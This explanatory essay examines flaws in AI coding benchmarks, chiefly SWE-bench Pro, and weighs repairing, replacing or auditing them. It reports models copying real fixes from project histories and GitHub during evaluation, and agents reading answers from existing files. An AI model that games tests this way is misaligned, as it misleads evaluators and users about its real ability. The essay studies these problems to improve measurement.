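OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks from the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale AI tried to limit contamination by using code under licences that might deter commercial developers from training on it, and by keeping another part of the benchmark private. When SWE-bench Pro launched, Scale AI reported that the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3 percent of the public tasks, while most top models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench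 Verified.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task's tests would instead fail a model that followed the instructions. Programmers had accidentally made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of", and the benchmark used the tests from before they corrected it.

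Models could also look up the answers, because the working environment included the project's later history, which contained the real fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5 to 50.6 percent and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, while several other models' scores hardly changed. Because the leak helps some models more than others, it can change their ranking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

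OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. Meanwhile, the best score had risen to 80.3 percent in eight months. Lenient tests explain only some of the passes on broken tasks, since even the engineers named them as the main fault in just 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions the engineers considered unfair, by guessing, remembering or copying.

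Scale AI chose to repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 642 tasks. The researchers had repaired 391 of these and discarded another 89. If a hidden test required something the instructions left out, they added it to the instructions. A second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution then had to solve the new version. They left the tests almost untouched, because weakening a test to fit its instructions would change what the benchmark measures. They also cut off internet access. In an earlier check, one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked the site.

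Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks, and even the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2 percent. Some of this improvement over the original is due to newer models, but the repairs clearly mattered, because a good part of the original's apparent difficulty came from bad instructions. In one task, the tests required an application's name to appear as "Sample", while the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No system had solved this task before the repair, and all five that Dan and colleagues compared solved it afterwards.

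By late 2026, the original SWE-bench Pro had lost its main endorsement, and the repaired version was too easy to rank the best models. A subset of 51 harder tasks produces scores from 52.9 to 98.0 percent but still doesn't separate the top four systems. Old and new scores also circulated side by side. In October, the software company Morph listed three scores, 61.5, 89.9 and 51.5 percent, each described as the best on SWE-bench Pro. They came from different test setups and parts of the benchmark.

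### How often do benchmarks establish what they measure?

SWE-bench Verified had more expert review than most benchmarks get. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles and found that 78.2 percent define what their benchmark measures, but 47.8 percent of those definitions are contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. They also found that only 53.4 percent of the articles give any evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure, and that 16 percent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

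These figures describe what researchers wrote, and a benchmark can measure something well even if its creators never argued that it does. The ratings also involve judgement, and when two reviewers rated the same articles, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.52. The review covers leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

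Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but mostly they didn't. The scoring format predicted agreement between some benchmarks better than the ability they were supposed to share, especially when another language model graded the answers.

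BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. One question, for example, is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that both often go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reasoning, and BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. A rewrite that preserved exactly what BBQ measures would still mix bias with reasoning ability.

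Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability may drive performance on nearly everything, in which case benchmarks that test distinct skills would still rank models similarly. But their method can detect some differences. As one would expect, benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests rank models in almost the reverse order of those that penalise refusing harmless ones.

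### Results, rankings and claims

When people say that a defence should preserve a benchmark's measurement, they may want to keep any of these:

- the result on each question, which matters to a researcher studying how one model's errors change
- the ranking of models, which matters to a customer choosing between them
- the claim about an ability, such as "this model can fix most of the bugs people report", which matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model at all

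A defence can change a benchmark's results and still support the claim the benchmark is used to make. In a hypothetical benchmark of ten bugs, model A can fix bugs 1 to 8 and model B can fix bugs 1 to 7. The tests for bugs 7 and 8 require function names that the bug reports don't mention. A has not seen the benchmark, but B has and remembers the names, so A passes six tests and B passes seven. If an evaluator adds the names to the reports, A passes eight and B still passes seven, which matches the number of bugs each can fix.

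| | Bugs the model can fix | Passes on the original | Passes on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Model B, contaminated | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A's results change on two of the ten tasks, so fidelity is 0.8. The repair also moves A ahead of B, which led on the original benchmark. But the benchmark now correctly measures the share of bugs each model can fix. Insisting on the original results would have meant rejecting the better measurement.

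A ranking can also stay much the same when the benchmark starts measuring something else. If knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rank models in much the same order, even replacing GSM8K with a history quiz might leave the ranking almost intact. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a defence has preserved what the benchmark measures. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team because a vendor's slide says "70% on SWE-bench Verified". The director is relying on a claim about ability, which could be false even if the ranking were correct.

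### The case for repair

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, criticise the habit of retiring a benchmark as soon as the best scores bunch together. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, in which AI agents must rerun the code behind published research. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers an agent could read from existing files. Many of these faults became visible only when agents were good enough to run into them, so retiring a benchmark at that point discards it just when it is easiest to correct.

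Repairing a benchmark also takes less work than replacing it. The engineers who reviewed the flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks spent 404 hours on them, far less than writing 642 new tasks would take. A repaired benchmark can still be useful when scores are close to the maximum. On the corrected CORE-Bench, five agents succeeded in 93 percent of repeated runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32 percent, an underconfidence that accuracy alone would not reveal.

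The best objection to repairing the benchmark is that correcting the questions doesn't undo memorisation. Dan and colleagues say their precautions stop models from looking up answers during the test but do nothing about memorisation in training. Nobody knows how much of the 99.4 percent is due to memorisation. Repair also preserves less continuity than it appears to, because a score on 642 corrected tasks without internet access is not comparable with an older score on 731. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting results on both versions, which would at least show how much the scores differ.

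However, scores on the original benchmark were already not fully comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch itself used 484. A score of 74.9 percent on 477 tasks could mean anywhere from about 71 to 76 percent on the full set.

### The case for replacement

OpenAI wants new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. Reports and tests from open-source projects were written for people who could ask each other questions, so they often don't form a self-contained task. A new benchmark can also reflect what models now do. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced one such replacement in November 2026. Its 100 tasks come from practising engineers, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The grader must give full marks to the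 reference solution and none to unchanged code. Pigott published 24 tasks and held back 76. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3 percent.

The strongest argument against replacing the original benchmark is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI stopped recommending after less than five months. Selecting tasks for difficulty makes such failures likely because it raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken, and the best models fail all of those and a tenth of the sound ones. If a developer keeps only the tasks that models fail, 50 of the 145 remaining tasks are broken, or about a third. Pigott also selected tasks that were hard for current models. The checks on the grader reduce this risk, but they can't show that the grader accepts every correct solution.

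New benchmarks can also stop being useful quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, in which 54.5 percent of those more than five years old were saturated, as were 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. Replacing a benchmark every two years would leave no long series of scores.

Replacement makes most sense for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, which has many faulty tasks and only 18 months of history. GSM8K has sounder questions and a longer record, so abandoning it would lose more.

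### The case for publishing audits with scores

Ganhotra would let developers keep reporting a benchmark, but only with an "audit trail" that lists what reviewers found and removed, the tests' unstated requirements, the evaluator's precautions against leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The same rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks. Neither of OpenAI's audits would meet this standard, because the company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task.

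Angulo and colleagues propose a similar record for each score. It has four fields: results for different groups of questions, how much effort and computation went into getting the model's answers, which kinds of contamination the evaluator controlled for, and whether the evaluator also tested the model on regenerated questions. Evaluators can enter "unknown", which lets them be honest about a closed model whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect, and shows readers which doubts remain.

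But a warning doesn't correct a score. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to the SWE-bench Pro result in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic included a similar footnote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7. As Ganhotra points out, both companies published the scores anyway. A reader who learns that contamination is "unknown" still can't tell whether a model that scored 80 percent would have scored 80 or 60 percent without it.

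Audit trails could also help developers prepare for the test. If an audit reveals that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a developer can train a model to use that name. The evaluator would do better to add the name to the task, so that every model gets the same information.
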